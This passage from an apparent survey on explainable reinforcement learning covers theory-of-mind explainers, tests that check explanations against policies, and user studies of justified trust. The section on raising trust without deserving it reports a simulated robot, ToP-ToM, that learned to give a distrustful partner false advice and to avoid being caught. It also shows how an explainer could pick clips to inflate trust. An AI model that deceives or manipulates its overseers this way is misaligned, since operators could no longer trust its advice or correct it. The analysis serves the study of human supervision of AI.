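This requires two models that a program can compare item by item, which rules out most trained networks. Shvo and colleagues describe two extensions for when the person's model is uncertain. One learns a simple model of what the person will accept as an explanation, and the other searches for explanations that work across a set of possible models.

Reconciliation also moves the person's model towards the robot's, which is a mistake when the person is right. For example, an operator who expects pedestrians near the parked van should keep that belief, even if the car was trained without pedestrians. An explainer can safely correct the operator's beliefs about what the policy will do, because the policy determines that, but beliefs about the street need to be checked against the street itself.

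### X-ToM

X-ToM, the system behind the definition of justified trust, explained image recognition and not a reinforcement-learning policy. Reinforcement learning trained only the explainer.

Akula and colleagues use three representations, each a graph of the body parts in a picture and the relations between them:

- the machine's interpretation of the picture;
- the user's understanding of the picture, as the machine infers it;
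- the machine's interpretation, as the user infers it.

The user plays a game in two phases. In the first, the user sees a blurred photograph and must work out, for example, whether a person is walking or running. The user picks from a list of questions, such as where the left arm is. The explainer answers by sharpening a circular patch of the picture, called a bubble, and then updates its estimate of what the user has understood. A bubble can show the arm itself, smaller parts from which the machine inferred the arm, or the larger part of the body around it. These correspond to the three ways the machine detects body parts.

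A recurrent neural network sets the size, sharpness and subject of each bubble. Akula and colleagues trained it on games with about 2,400 crowd workers. Its reward depended on whether users solved the task, how satisfied they were with the bubbles, and how confident they were. Confidence raised the reward for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, which is a sensible protection against an explainer that only reassures users.

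To test the value of the user model, the researchers trained a second explainer without it. They also had three graduate students choose bubbles by hand.

| Who or what chose the bubbles | Games | Tasks solved | Bubbles per game | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer with a user model | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| Explainer without a user model | 500 | 77.1% | 28 | 0.42 |
| Graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 | 0.62 |

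The user model made explanations much shorter but only slightly more successful. The students needed fewer bubbles still.

The second phase of the game measures trust. The user sees new, sharp photographs and predicts, for instance, which of four pictures the machine will find the left arm in. A program compares these predictions with what the machine does and calculates justified positive and negative trust for each of the three ways of detecting a body part.

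In a study of 120 people without a background in computer vision, one group used X-ToM, another saw only the machine's answers, and a third saw the answers with saliency maps. Both kinds of justified trust were significantly higher in the X-ToM group than in the other two. Saliency maps did no better than answers alone. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of theory of mind, because X-ToM also offered a dialogue and showed how the machine detects body parts, which the test covered. The right comparison would have been the explainer without a user model, but the trust study didn't include it.

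The user model is also narrower than the name suggests. The explainer chooses each bubble using its estimate of what the user has understood about the picture. The user's beliefs about the machine enter only in the second phase, where they are measured.

### CX-ToM

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a later system, comes closer to isolating the effect. It explains an image classifier's answer by identifying the smallest set of visible features that would change it. For example, adding wool and removing the beard and horns would change "goat" to "sheep". The system uses its model of the user to choose which comparison to show. If the classifier labels a picture "woman", the system compares "woman" with "man" for a user who doubts that the classifier can tell women from men, and with "deer" for a user who doubts that it can recognise people at all.

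Participants studied 25 pictures and then predicted the classifier's answers for 8 new ones. The table shows their justified trust, which this study reports as a single figure for right and wrong decisions combined.

| | Non-experts | Experts in computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Feature changes, without the user model | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Feature changes, with the user model | 72.1% | 74.5% |

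Almost all of the improvement came from the type of explanation. The user model added three or four percentage points, in groups of 12 non-experts and 5 experts. Each participant had eight test pictures, so the gain was about three answers out of 96 for the non-experts and fewer than two out of 40 for the experts. The single figure also does not show whether people became better at spotting the classifier's mistakes.

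### Personalised decision support

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling and Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, combine a user model with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and test the combination on people playing a bomb-disposal game. In each round, the player saw the type of bomb, the distance to their teammates and the time left, and chose whether to work alone or call for help. Some bombs needed help, but calling took longer when the teammates were far away. The game didn't display exactly how long each option would take, so players had to learn this. The game ended after 12 bombs or when time ran out.

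The system has three parts. The trained policy recommends an action. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, represents how the player decides. The third part is a program that determines when to intervene and what message to give.

A search program tries different diagrams for the network and keeps the one that best fits the player's recent choices, so an arrow from "time" to "action" means the player seems to take time into account. After each new choice, the program updates the probabilities, and it regularly searches for a better diagram. The network then predicts the player's next action and estimates how certain that prediction is.

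The system steps in only if the network is confident enough and its prediction differs from the policy's recommendation. To find a reason, it changes one feature at a time and counts how many steps it takes to change the policy's choice. Suppose the policy recommends working alone, but would recommend calling for help if the teammates were one step closer or if there were three more units of time. Distance then has more influence on the policy's choice. But if the player already considers distance and ignores time, the system uses time to explain the recommendation. It would tell the player that calling for help may take too long and leave fewer bombs within reach.

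Li and colleagues assigned 214 participants to four groups:

- **User model and policy:** the full system.
- **Policy only:** recommendations in randomly chosen rounds, as often as in the first group (9.5% of rounds), with the policy's most important feature as the reason.
- **Tips only:** general advice on strategy, prompted by the player's last action.
- **No help.**

Each person played three practice games and nine that counted. The group with the full system scored significantly higher than each of the other three. The network predicted players' actions correctly 86.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the best of four standard methods. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network adapting to each player during the game.

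They measured two kinds of compliance with the recommendations:

| | User model and policy | Policy only |
|---|---|---|
| Took the recommended action in that round | 86.9% | 90.1% |
| Took the named feature into account afterwards | 48.1% | 22.7% |

The system without a user model scored better in the first row, probably because its random timing often led it to recommend what players were about to do anyway. The second row suggests that naming an overlooked feature changes how people decide. But the difference may be exaggerated, because the measure is based on whether the named feature appears in a player's network after the message, and only the full system deliberately picked features that were missing beforehand. The two systems also differed in timing and content, so we can't tell which improved the scores.

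The more serious gap for supervision is that Li and colleagues did not measure trust or include bad recommendations. Their system treats the policy as the expert and steps in when it predicts that the person will disagree. Disagreement in this game usually meant that the player had missed something, but in a hospital it might mean that the doctor has noticed something the policy can't observe. People followed almost 87% of the full system's recommendations, despite the prediction that they would do something else. If the policy were wrong, the same persuasiveness would keep the operator from correcting it.

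The network also represents how players make their own decisions, not what they believe about the policy. The system therefore teaches people to do the task more like the policy does. To help an operator who has to know when the policy fails, a system needs a model of what the operator believes about the policy.

### Robots and language models

More recent work on robots has the same gap. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, assessed eight studies against seven criteria for good explanations. All eight tested their ideas on people, and in some of them participants found robots that reason about human beliefs more helpful or trustworthy. But none examined whether the information the robot gave matched its internal reasoning, and none reported how many interactions succeeded and failed. Only two reported at least 100 participants.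 Bauer and colleagues suggest combining theory of mind with explainable reinforcement learning to close the gap, but have not built such a system.

Language models can infer what a user believes from ordinary conversation, without a list of candidate policies. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether better scores on theory-of-mind tests make such models more useful. They applied methods to two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, that had raised the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about stories. Two of the methods change the model's instructions, and two train it further.

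No method produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, such as solving maths and physics problems with a user, writing code or editing documents. One further-trained version of Llama got significantly worse at physics, falling from 74.8% to 68.2%. The methods helped GPT-4o a little with emotional support, raising its average rating in one test from 7.37 to at most 7.58, but further training lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct. When 100 people talked to the different versions about personal problems, they showed no significant preference for any version.

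Gong and colleagues' results give reason not to judge an explainer by its score on theory-of-mind tests. A model may correctly identify a story character's false belief and still fail to detect one held by the operator it is talking to. However, the study did not test the models on explaining a policy, and stronger models may make better use of what they infer.

### When the inferred beliefs are wrong

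An explainer with a mistaken model of the operator can do worse than one with no model. Shvo and colleagues describe three such mistakes. If Mary forgets that Bob knows about the hole, she tells him about both the hole and the rain, which wastes his time but does no other harm. If she confuses him with Tom, she mentions only the hole, and he still doesn't understand why the floor is wet. If she wrongly thinks he already knows that the floor is wet, she says nothing.

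The last mistake is the most dangerous for an operator because nobody notices it. Suppose the explainer assumes that an operator assigns a probability of 0.3 to the correct braking rule, but the operator really assigns it 0.05. After the mattress clip, the explainer's estimate rises to 0.63, but the operator's actual belief rises only to 0.17. If the explainer stopped here because its estimate favoured the correct rule, the operator would still expect the car to brake for almost anything.

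The true policy may also be missing from the list of candidates. If the car recognises objects well by day and badly at night, neither of the two rules is right, and no number of clips can lead a program to a belief it cannot represent. The operator's belief may be missing from the list too. Someone who thinks the car brakes only when it has a passenger will give puzzling answers to a quiz designed around the other two rules.

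Even a correct estimate of what someone believes now doesn't show what they will conclude from an example. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of generalising. After seeing the car stop for a van, one person might infer that its goal is to avoid collisions, and so expect it to stop for a mattress too. Another might expect it to stop only for things that resemble a van.

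Lage and colleagues built one summary method for each way of generalising and tried both on simulated learners in a grid, a Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment. The learners generally reproduced the policy best when the summary assumed their own way of generalising. A study with 147 people, using the grid and the HIV simulator, found that people generalise differently in different contexts, and that matching the summary to how they generalise can improve their predictions. An explainer therefore can't use the same model of how operators learn for every task.

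Repeated quizzes can catch some of these errors, because the program can revise its estimate of what an operator believes when the operator's answers don't match it. A simpler precaution is to show every operator the policy's most dangerous failures, regardless of what the program estimates they already know. This takes informed operators a little extra time but protects those whose knowledge the program has misjudged.

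### Raising trust without deserving it

A model of what increases someone's trust can be used just as well to increase trust in a policy that doesn't deserve it. Suppose the car brakes for one in five of the obstacles it fails to recognise. A clip of such a case has a probability of 0.8 if the car brakes for every obstacle and 0.2 if it brakes only for recognised ones. Showing it to the operator from the worked example would raise their belief in the wrong rule from 0.7 to 0.90. The clip is genuine and the operator reasons correctly from it, but they are deceived because they don't know it was selected to raise their trust.

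The same program can pick both this clip and the mattress clip. Only its target differs: trust in one case and belief in the true policy in the other.

A robot's manner can have a similar effect. In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, Páez (2020) considers the reverse problem, in which people attribute beliefs and intentions to a robot. He finds too little evidence to say whether this makes people trust robots more. But he argues that if it does, designers who make robots easier to read in this way may obscure the actual causes of the robots' decisions. An operator who hears that the car "wanted to be careful" may feel that this explains its behaviour, but learn nothing about which objects it recognises.

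*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) shows how a policy can learn to manipulate by itself. In its simulated card game, an opponent lays cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that knows the truth advises its human partner whether to accuse the opponent of cheating. The simulated partner's trust rises when the revealed cards prove the advice right and falls when they prove it wrong. When trust is low, the partner tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises.

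A robot rewarded only for the team's results learned to give a distrustful partner false advice, so that the partner would do the right thing by rejecting it. This is risky when the opponent is cheating, because the partner makes an accusation against the robot's advice and the revealed cards show that the advice was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the partner rejects the robot's false advice to accuse, so the cards stay face down and nobody finds out.

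Yu and colleagues then added the partner's estimated trust to the reward, either always or only when trust was low. They recommend the second version.

| Robot's reward | False advice that worked, opponent cheating | False advice that worked, opponent honest | Correct team decisions, low trust | Correct team decisions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team results only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% | 74% |
| Results, plus trust always | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% | 68% |
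| Results, plus trust when it is low | 192 | 1,468 | 42% | 63% |
| None (random advice) | – | – | 53% | 61% |

The recommended version deceived its partner less than half as often as the robot rewarded only for results, but the partner could not detect almost nine-tenths of the remaining deceptions. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and team results, but it would be a poor one for an operator, because the robot has learned to avoid being caught. The team also made barely more correct decisions than it did with random advice.

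It is doubtful that the recommended version of the robot even protected trust. If the last column is an average over rounds with low and high trust, trust was low in roughly 30% of that version's rounds, compared with between 6% and 19% for the version whose reward always included trust.

This happened in simulation, with a partner programmed to reject advice it distrusts. A real person might ignore the robot instead, which would give it less to exploit. But the robot deceived its partner without being instructed to. It could estimate the partner's trust, honest advice did not always maximise its reward, and the partner could not always check the advice. A hospital or a car manufacturer could create the same conditions by rewarding an explainer for how often operators accept its recommendations. Rewarding it instead for how well operators predict the policy's decisions, and counting the policy's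 errors separately, would remove the gain from a misleading clip.

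## Checking explanations against the policy

An explanation can mislead an operator even if nobody chose it to raise trust. The program that writes it is usually separate from the policy, so it can produce a sensible explanation for a decision that the policy reached in some other way. People tend to accept explanations that sound sensible, as the researchers did with the taxi's swapped Shapley values.

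*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined the gap between plausible and faithful explanations in image models by planting a shortcut, a cue that lets a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Training methods that made explanations look more sensible did not reliably make them match the model better. One method made the models more robust to changes in the shortcut but made their explanations less faithful.

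Engineers need to check an explanation against the policy before an operator sees it. They can change the features cited in the explanation, compare the actions predicted from it with the policy's actions, repeat the calculation, and test the method on a policy with a known fault.

### Changing the features

If an explanation attributes braking to the wet road, engineers can change the input to a dry road and run the policy again. If the car still brakes, the explanation is doubtful but could be right, because another feature, such as darkness, may be enough on its own to make it brake. Engineers therefore also have to test combinations of changes, as MeanRESP does. *STACHE* automates this search for policies with discrete features. Starting from the current state, it finds the connected region of states in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that alter the action. It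 queries the policy itself rather than a substitute model that could be wrong.

Researchers who used saliency maps seldom checked their explanations against the policy at first. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. Only three of these claims came with further evidence. Some of the claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

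They then tested three claims by changing the state of Atari games:

- **Tunnels in Breakout.** The player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and the map highlighted a gap in the wall. A popular interpretation was that agents learn to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the highlighting changed, so it depended on where the tunnel was.
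- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent on the map as the player's own figure. The researchers altered the display in four ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent played worse, to varying degrees, but the map highlighted the score much as before.
- **Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to be more prominent when they were close. For one of the five enemies, the recorded game showed a weak correlation of −0.275 between distance and prominence, but this shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved the enemy themselves.

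The Breakout test measured only how the saliency map changed, so the agent may still have aimed at some tunnels. But the map was not good evidence that it did. Atrey and colleagues recommend using such maps to suggest hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five saliency-map methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that stays the same after this cannot reflect what the agent learned. Most maps changed, but those from a well-known blurring method barely did when the researchers randomized the output layer. The method measured changes across all actions, and measuring only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025)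 includes the same kind of test in a general framework for assessing explanations.

In another test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole screen and uncovered pixels in the saliency map's order of importance. With a good map, the network's preference for its original action should return quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. When random noise covered the screen, randomly generated maps beat all the standard methods in two of the games. Some methods overtook the random maps after the researchers changed how those methods hid pixels, but then did badly when the test used black pixels. A fidelity score can therefore depend on whether the explanation method and the test hide information in the same way. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as a mainly exploratory tool, and tries to make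 their use more systematic.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides standard tests for explanations based on named features or images. A program masks the features that an explanation ranks highest, then those it ranks lowest, and compares the policy's output before and after. Masking the highest-ranked features should change the output more. However, the mask is often a zero, which can be a real reading. For a lunar lander, zeros for position, speed and angle describe a craft upright and motionless at the landing pad.

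*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of the test that measures how much the agent's performance falls. This measure suits explanations of outcomes, but explanations of behaviour should be judged by changes in the agent's actions.

### Comparing predicted and actual actions

If an explanation comes from a substitute model, engineers also have to check that the substitute acts like the policy. The usual measure of fidelity is the share of test states in which both choose the same action. *ReShap*, for example, counts every state equally.

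Suppose engineers compare a decision tree with the car's policy in 10,000 states. In 9,900 of them the road is clear, and both the tree and the policy keep the car at the same speed. In the other 100 the car is approaching a parked van on a wet street, where the policy brakes but the tree keeps the car at the same speed.

| Situation | States | Same action | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
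| Parked van, wet street | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **9,900** | **99%** |

Suppose a driving policy brakes for vans, which appear in 1% of states, and holds its speed in all others. A decision tree with the single rule "always hold your speed" would choose the same action as the policy in 99% of states, so its fidelity would be 99%. Fidelity would also be 99% if the policy held its speed at the vans and the tree braked. An operator who relied on that tree would trust the car where it was dangerous. A random test of 100 states could miss the problem, because it has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no vans.

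Fidelity also doesn't measure how much each disagreement matters. In the earlier example, holding speed at the van lowers expected return by 3.59 compared with braking, while braking needlessly on an open road lowers it by 1. A tree that is wrong at 100 vans and a tree that is wrong on 100 open roads both have a fidelity of 99%, but the first loses a total of 359 in expected return and the second loses 100. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out that most methods for building substitutes only match behaviour, without using the values of actions. For a safety check, these values should come from a trusted simulator, not from the policy itself.

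Fidelity can also fall when conditions get worse. Shefin and colleagues' graph predicted 63.4% of an agent's actions in normal conditions but only 42.8% when the agent was under attack. Even a model that agrees closely with the policy in each state can behave differently over time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely tracked the forces a network used to balance a pole on a cart, but it switched rapidly between extremes while the network adjusted the force smoothly.

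*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) converts networks into decision trees for formal verification and reports the trees' average fidelity to the networks over 20,000 recorded decisions not used to build the trees. A proof about a tree applies to its network only where the two act alike, and the average does not show whether they do so in dangerous states.

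Engineers should therefore report fidelity separately for dangerous states, and create more of these states if the records contain too few. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) does this for training by altering recorded states and adding artificial ones in which agents are close to obstacles, walls or each other and moving towards them. The same approach would work for testing explanations, and engineers can check what the policy would do in these states without putting a real vehicle in danger. They need many dangerous states, because even a tree that agreed with the policy in all 100 tested could plausibly disagree in about 3% of such states overall.

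### Repeating the calculation

Many explanation programs use random samples, so a second run can give a different answer. Suppose five runs for the same braking decision give these made-up credits:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Distance | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

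The averages are equal, but an operator who saw only one run would think that distance mattered either much more or much less than the wet road. The program should take more samples before it shows either number. *φ-Table* (2025) applies a similar check to a substitute model by resampling the data and reporting both the model's fidelity and how stable its coefficients are.

Xiong and colleagues instead change the state slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. A large change is a warning sign, but it can be correct. If a car brakes only when a van is less than 40 m away, its explanations at 39 m and 41 m should differ. A stable explanation can also be wrong, since a program that gave distance as the reason for every action would be perfectly stable.

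### Planting a fault

For most trained policies, nobody knows the correct explanation. Engineers can still test an explanation method by building a fault into a policy and checking whether the explanation reveals it. In a 2021 study, researchers hid the ship's position from an agent that played Space Invaders. The rate at which non-experts identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they were shown altered game states in which the agent would have acted differently.

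Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, recount that study and plan a benchmark, EvalXRL, to compare many methods on the same faults. A language model that writes code receives a faulty agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. In one planned fault, a cooling controller's temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. In another, a traffic-light controller has trained only on off-peak traffic. The repair score is:

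(performance after repair − performance with the fault) / (performance without the fault − performance with the fault)

Suppose an agent scores 100 without the fault and 40 with it. If the coder raises the faulty agent's score to 85 with an explanation, the repair score is 45/60, or 0.75. If the coder raises it to 70 without one, the repair score is 0.50, so the explanation is credited only with the difference, 0.25. This comparison is needed because an earlier benchmark, ALMANACS, found that none of the explanation methods it tested helped an automated predictor more than giving it no explanation.

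Rachum and colleagues expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real but irrelevant symptom. They have published the design but no results yet. Even a high score would be indirect evidence for an operator, who has to notice a fault while the agent is running and can't read the code or retrain the agent.

### Explanations worded by a language model

A language model can turn Shapley values or a path through a decision tree into readable sentences. It can also add an intention, a cause or a general rule that the calculation does not support.

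Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, checked explanations against the policies of two simulated rescuers, one clearing rubble and the other treating victims. They wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the real reason for each action. Some agents searched every room before clearing any rubble, while others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. In some states, both strategies led to the same move.

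When the agent was searching, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of these ambiguous cases if it received the path through a tree that imitated the agent. If it received recorded states and actions instead, or no information about the agent's behaviour, it was never right and assumed that the agent put clearing rubble and rescuing victims first. Even with the path, it identified the agent's specific goal in only 35% of these cases.

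The 29 people in the study could not reliably detect invented facts in the explanations, and these facts did not significantly reduce how well participants predicted the agent's next action. A good score on a prediction test therefore does not show that every sentence in an explanation is true.

*Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models understand trained agents from records of their behaviour. The models had to predict the agent's next action and how each state variable would change. The table shows the best average among GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

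| Task | Next action correct | Changes in state correct |
|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 87% | 41% |
| Swinging a two-link arm | 65% | 0.4% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 17% | 8% |

Some errors were misreadings. One model read a position of −0.5729 as 0.5729, and another stated that the car had been accelerating to the right when its last three actions were to the left. GPT-4o made no errors of logic or arithmetic in 50 answers the researchers reviewed, though it sometimes misunderstood the task or lacked information. Current models are much stronger and would probably make fewer such mistakes.

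A language model's tendency to assume that a policy behaves sensibly is a greater danger to an operator, because it can hide the policy's faults. Near the end of the hill task, GPT-3.5 predicted that the car would accelerate left to avoid overshooting, although the car always accelerated right, and longer records did not correct this. Lu and colleagues also suspected that models judge actions by what an ideal agent would do, but their comparison found no statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues' ambiguous cases are clearer evidence. A stronger model would not fully solve the problem, because when a single move fits two strategies, no model can tell from that move which one the policy is following.

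Lu and colleagues advise experts to check a language model's reasoning before non-experts see it. Software can do much of this checking if it splits the explanation into separate claims. For example, a language model might explain why the earlier car, which brakes on wet roads but ignores parked vans, braked near a van on a wet street.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The van is 30 m away. | Compare with the recorded state | True |
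| The car is braking because of the van. | Remove the van and run the policy again | False, it still brakes |
| The car is braking because the road is wet. | Enter a dry road and run the policy again | True, it holds its speed |
| Braking makes a collision less likely. | Simulate both actions many times | True |
| The car generally brakes for parked vans. | Run the policy near vans in varied conditions | False on dry roads |
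| The car wants to protect pedestrians. | None, unless it predicts some action | Delete |

The wording should make clear that the claim about collisions describes an effect of braking, not why the policy brakes. These checks can't find a cause that the explanation leaves out, such as the irrational drivers that AXIS missed.

Some robots and self-driving cars run on models that write out their reasoning and choose an action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely appears consistent with the action from reasoning that helps to cause it. Engineers can test whether the reasoning affects the action by editing the text. If a car writes "the light is red" and brakes, they can change "red" to "green" without changing the camera image. If the car brakes just as before, the sentence probably had little effect on its decision.

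## Testing whether explanations make people's trust justified

An explanation can describe a policy correctly and still not help the operator, who may misread it, ignore it, or spend so long on it that it's too late to act. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others, and compare how well each group supervises the policy.

### Designing the test

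Suppose researchers want to test an explanation of how the car behaves when it approaches parked vans. They show participants clips that stop just before the car makes a decision, and for each clip they ask what the car will do next, whether that is the right thing to do, and whether the participant would take over. The first question is not enough by itself, because a participant can predict that the car will hold its speed past the van and see nothing wrong with that.

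The clips need to include far more of the policy's wrong decisions than occur in ordinary driving, and the researchers need to score right and wrong decisions separately. The table shows why, using made-up figures for how often people let the car go ahead.

| | Right decisions allowed | Wrong decisions allowed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Explanation that makes people suspicious of everything | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
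| Explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

With the explanation that makes them suspicious, people stop 45% of the wrong decisions instead of 25%, but they also stop three times as many right ones. The gap between the percentages of wrong and right decisions they stop is unchanged, so they are no better at telling the two apart. Every group has to see the same clips, because a high share of errors can make people suspicious by itself.

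Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a control group that gets no explanations, to check whether people could guess the answers without them. They suggest that this group could receive a plain description of the agent's next action. This makes the comparison stricter because it tests whether knowing the reasons for an action adds anything to knowing the action alone.

They also compare several objective measures. Predictions of the next action are easy to score, but people can sometimes guess correctly, and the predictions reveal little about an agent that takes thousands of actions. Asking people to identify the agent's overall goal suits long tasks better, but requires researchers to train several agents with different goals. Response times are easy to record but noisy. Each measure is also unsuitable for testing some explanations. For example, an explanation that includes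 the next action gives away the answer to a prediction test. Their list has no measure of reliance, which a test of supervision also needs.

### Predicting a StarCraft agent

Madumal and colleagues tested their action influence models on 120 online workers in the United States, in four groups of 30. Each participant watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. Three of the groups could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action:

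- One group saw abstract causal explanations, taken from the action influence model.
- Another saw a detailed version, which added the agent's low-level actions.
- The third saw which variables an action was likely to increase, a simpler and older kind of explanation.

The fourth group saw only the clips. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, for a maximum of 16. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect.

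| Explanation | Mean score | Gain over no explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 2.4 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 1.7 | 0.097 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.4 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | – | – |

The abstract causal explanations also beat the relevant-variable ones (p = 0.034) but did not differ significantly from the detailed version (p = 0.735), so there is no good evidence that the extra detail did harm.

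A gain of 2.4 points is a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and people without explanations barely did better than that. Yet participants almost never chose this answer, and counting it as wrong lowered no group's average by more than 0.1. People who knew little about the agent still guessed, which would be a dangerous habit in an operator.

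The explanations had no significant effect on trust, which was measured by participants' ratings of their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. Madumal and colleagues had expected better understanding to increase trust. They suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy player. If it plays badly, people who understand it better ought to trust it less. Average trust could also stay the same if people trusted the agent's good decisions more and its bad ones less.

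The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested explanations that name a later action that the current action makes possible. Each of 90 participants saw three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
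| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than none in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only in the building task. Unlike in the other two scenarios, participants in that task chose their own action instead of predicting the agent's, and the correct choice was the one that best supported the agent. An explanation that names the step the agent is working towards is useful for this. But the scoring assumes that the agent's plan is good, and an operator has to judge whether it is.

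Some of the smaller differences are less certain than they look. The main statistical test treats the 120 answers in each cell as independent, although each person gave four of them. For causal explanations in the fighting scenario, this test gives p = 0.019, but a test that compares people rather than answers gives p = 0.056.

Neither study reported separate results for cases where the agent made mistakes. Both therefore show that explanations can improve people's mental models, but not that explanations help people catch errors.

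### Saliency maps and reward bars

The experiment with 124 people mentioned earlier, reported in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to testing this. The researchers built a game in which an agent controls a tank and chooses which of four map quadrants to attack. The participants were at Oregon State University and had never taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the agent's estimate of future reward of each type, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. In sessions of about two hours, participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing any explanation of it. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

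People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither one alone significantly improved descriptions compared with no explanation.

The agent's Q-values also had a flaw. While learning, the agent sometimes acted at random and damaged its own side. It no longer did this after training, but its Q-values still included the expected losses. Eight participants described these unfounded predictions of loss, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The bars therefore made the error visible, as reward decomposition should, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw them did not mention it.

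The prediction results were more mixed. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate of the four groups, and the group with none was the most accurate. In one case, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations predicted this by assuming the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while a participant with both explanations weighed several factors and chose the wrong target.

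People who had seen the reward bars did better in three other decisions, which involved enemy tanks. People tended to expect the agent to destroy a tank that was threatening a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. In one of these decisions, 77% of all participants were wrong. An average over all 14 decisions would have hidden both effects. No group became more accurate as the session went on.

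Participants who saw reward bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. An operator with eight minutes per decision, as these participants had for most of the game, might find that acceptable, but a driver could not.

### The format people prefer

People may prefer the less helpful of two explanations that contain the same information. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 online workers a simulated car on a motorway. They described the car's policy as a decision tree, plain text, simplified text with indentation, or program code. Each participant predicted the car's next moves in four clips, then received one of the descriptions and predicted the moves again.

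People got an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the tree than with either kind of text, but they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The more computer science people knew, the worse the text did compared with the tree and the code.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also asked how confident people were in each prediction, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. They added this number for a correct prediction, subtracted it for a wrong one, and compared the totals before and after the explanation. For example, someone who first gets two predictions right and two wrong, each with a confidence of 0.6, scores 0. If they get three right after the explanation, each with a confidence of 0.8, and one wrong with a confidence of 0.2, they score 2.2. People therefore score higher if they know when they might be wrong, which the StarCraft scores hardly captured. The tree was significantly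 better than the simplified text on this measure too.

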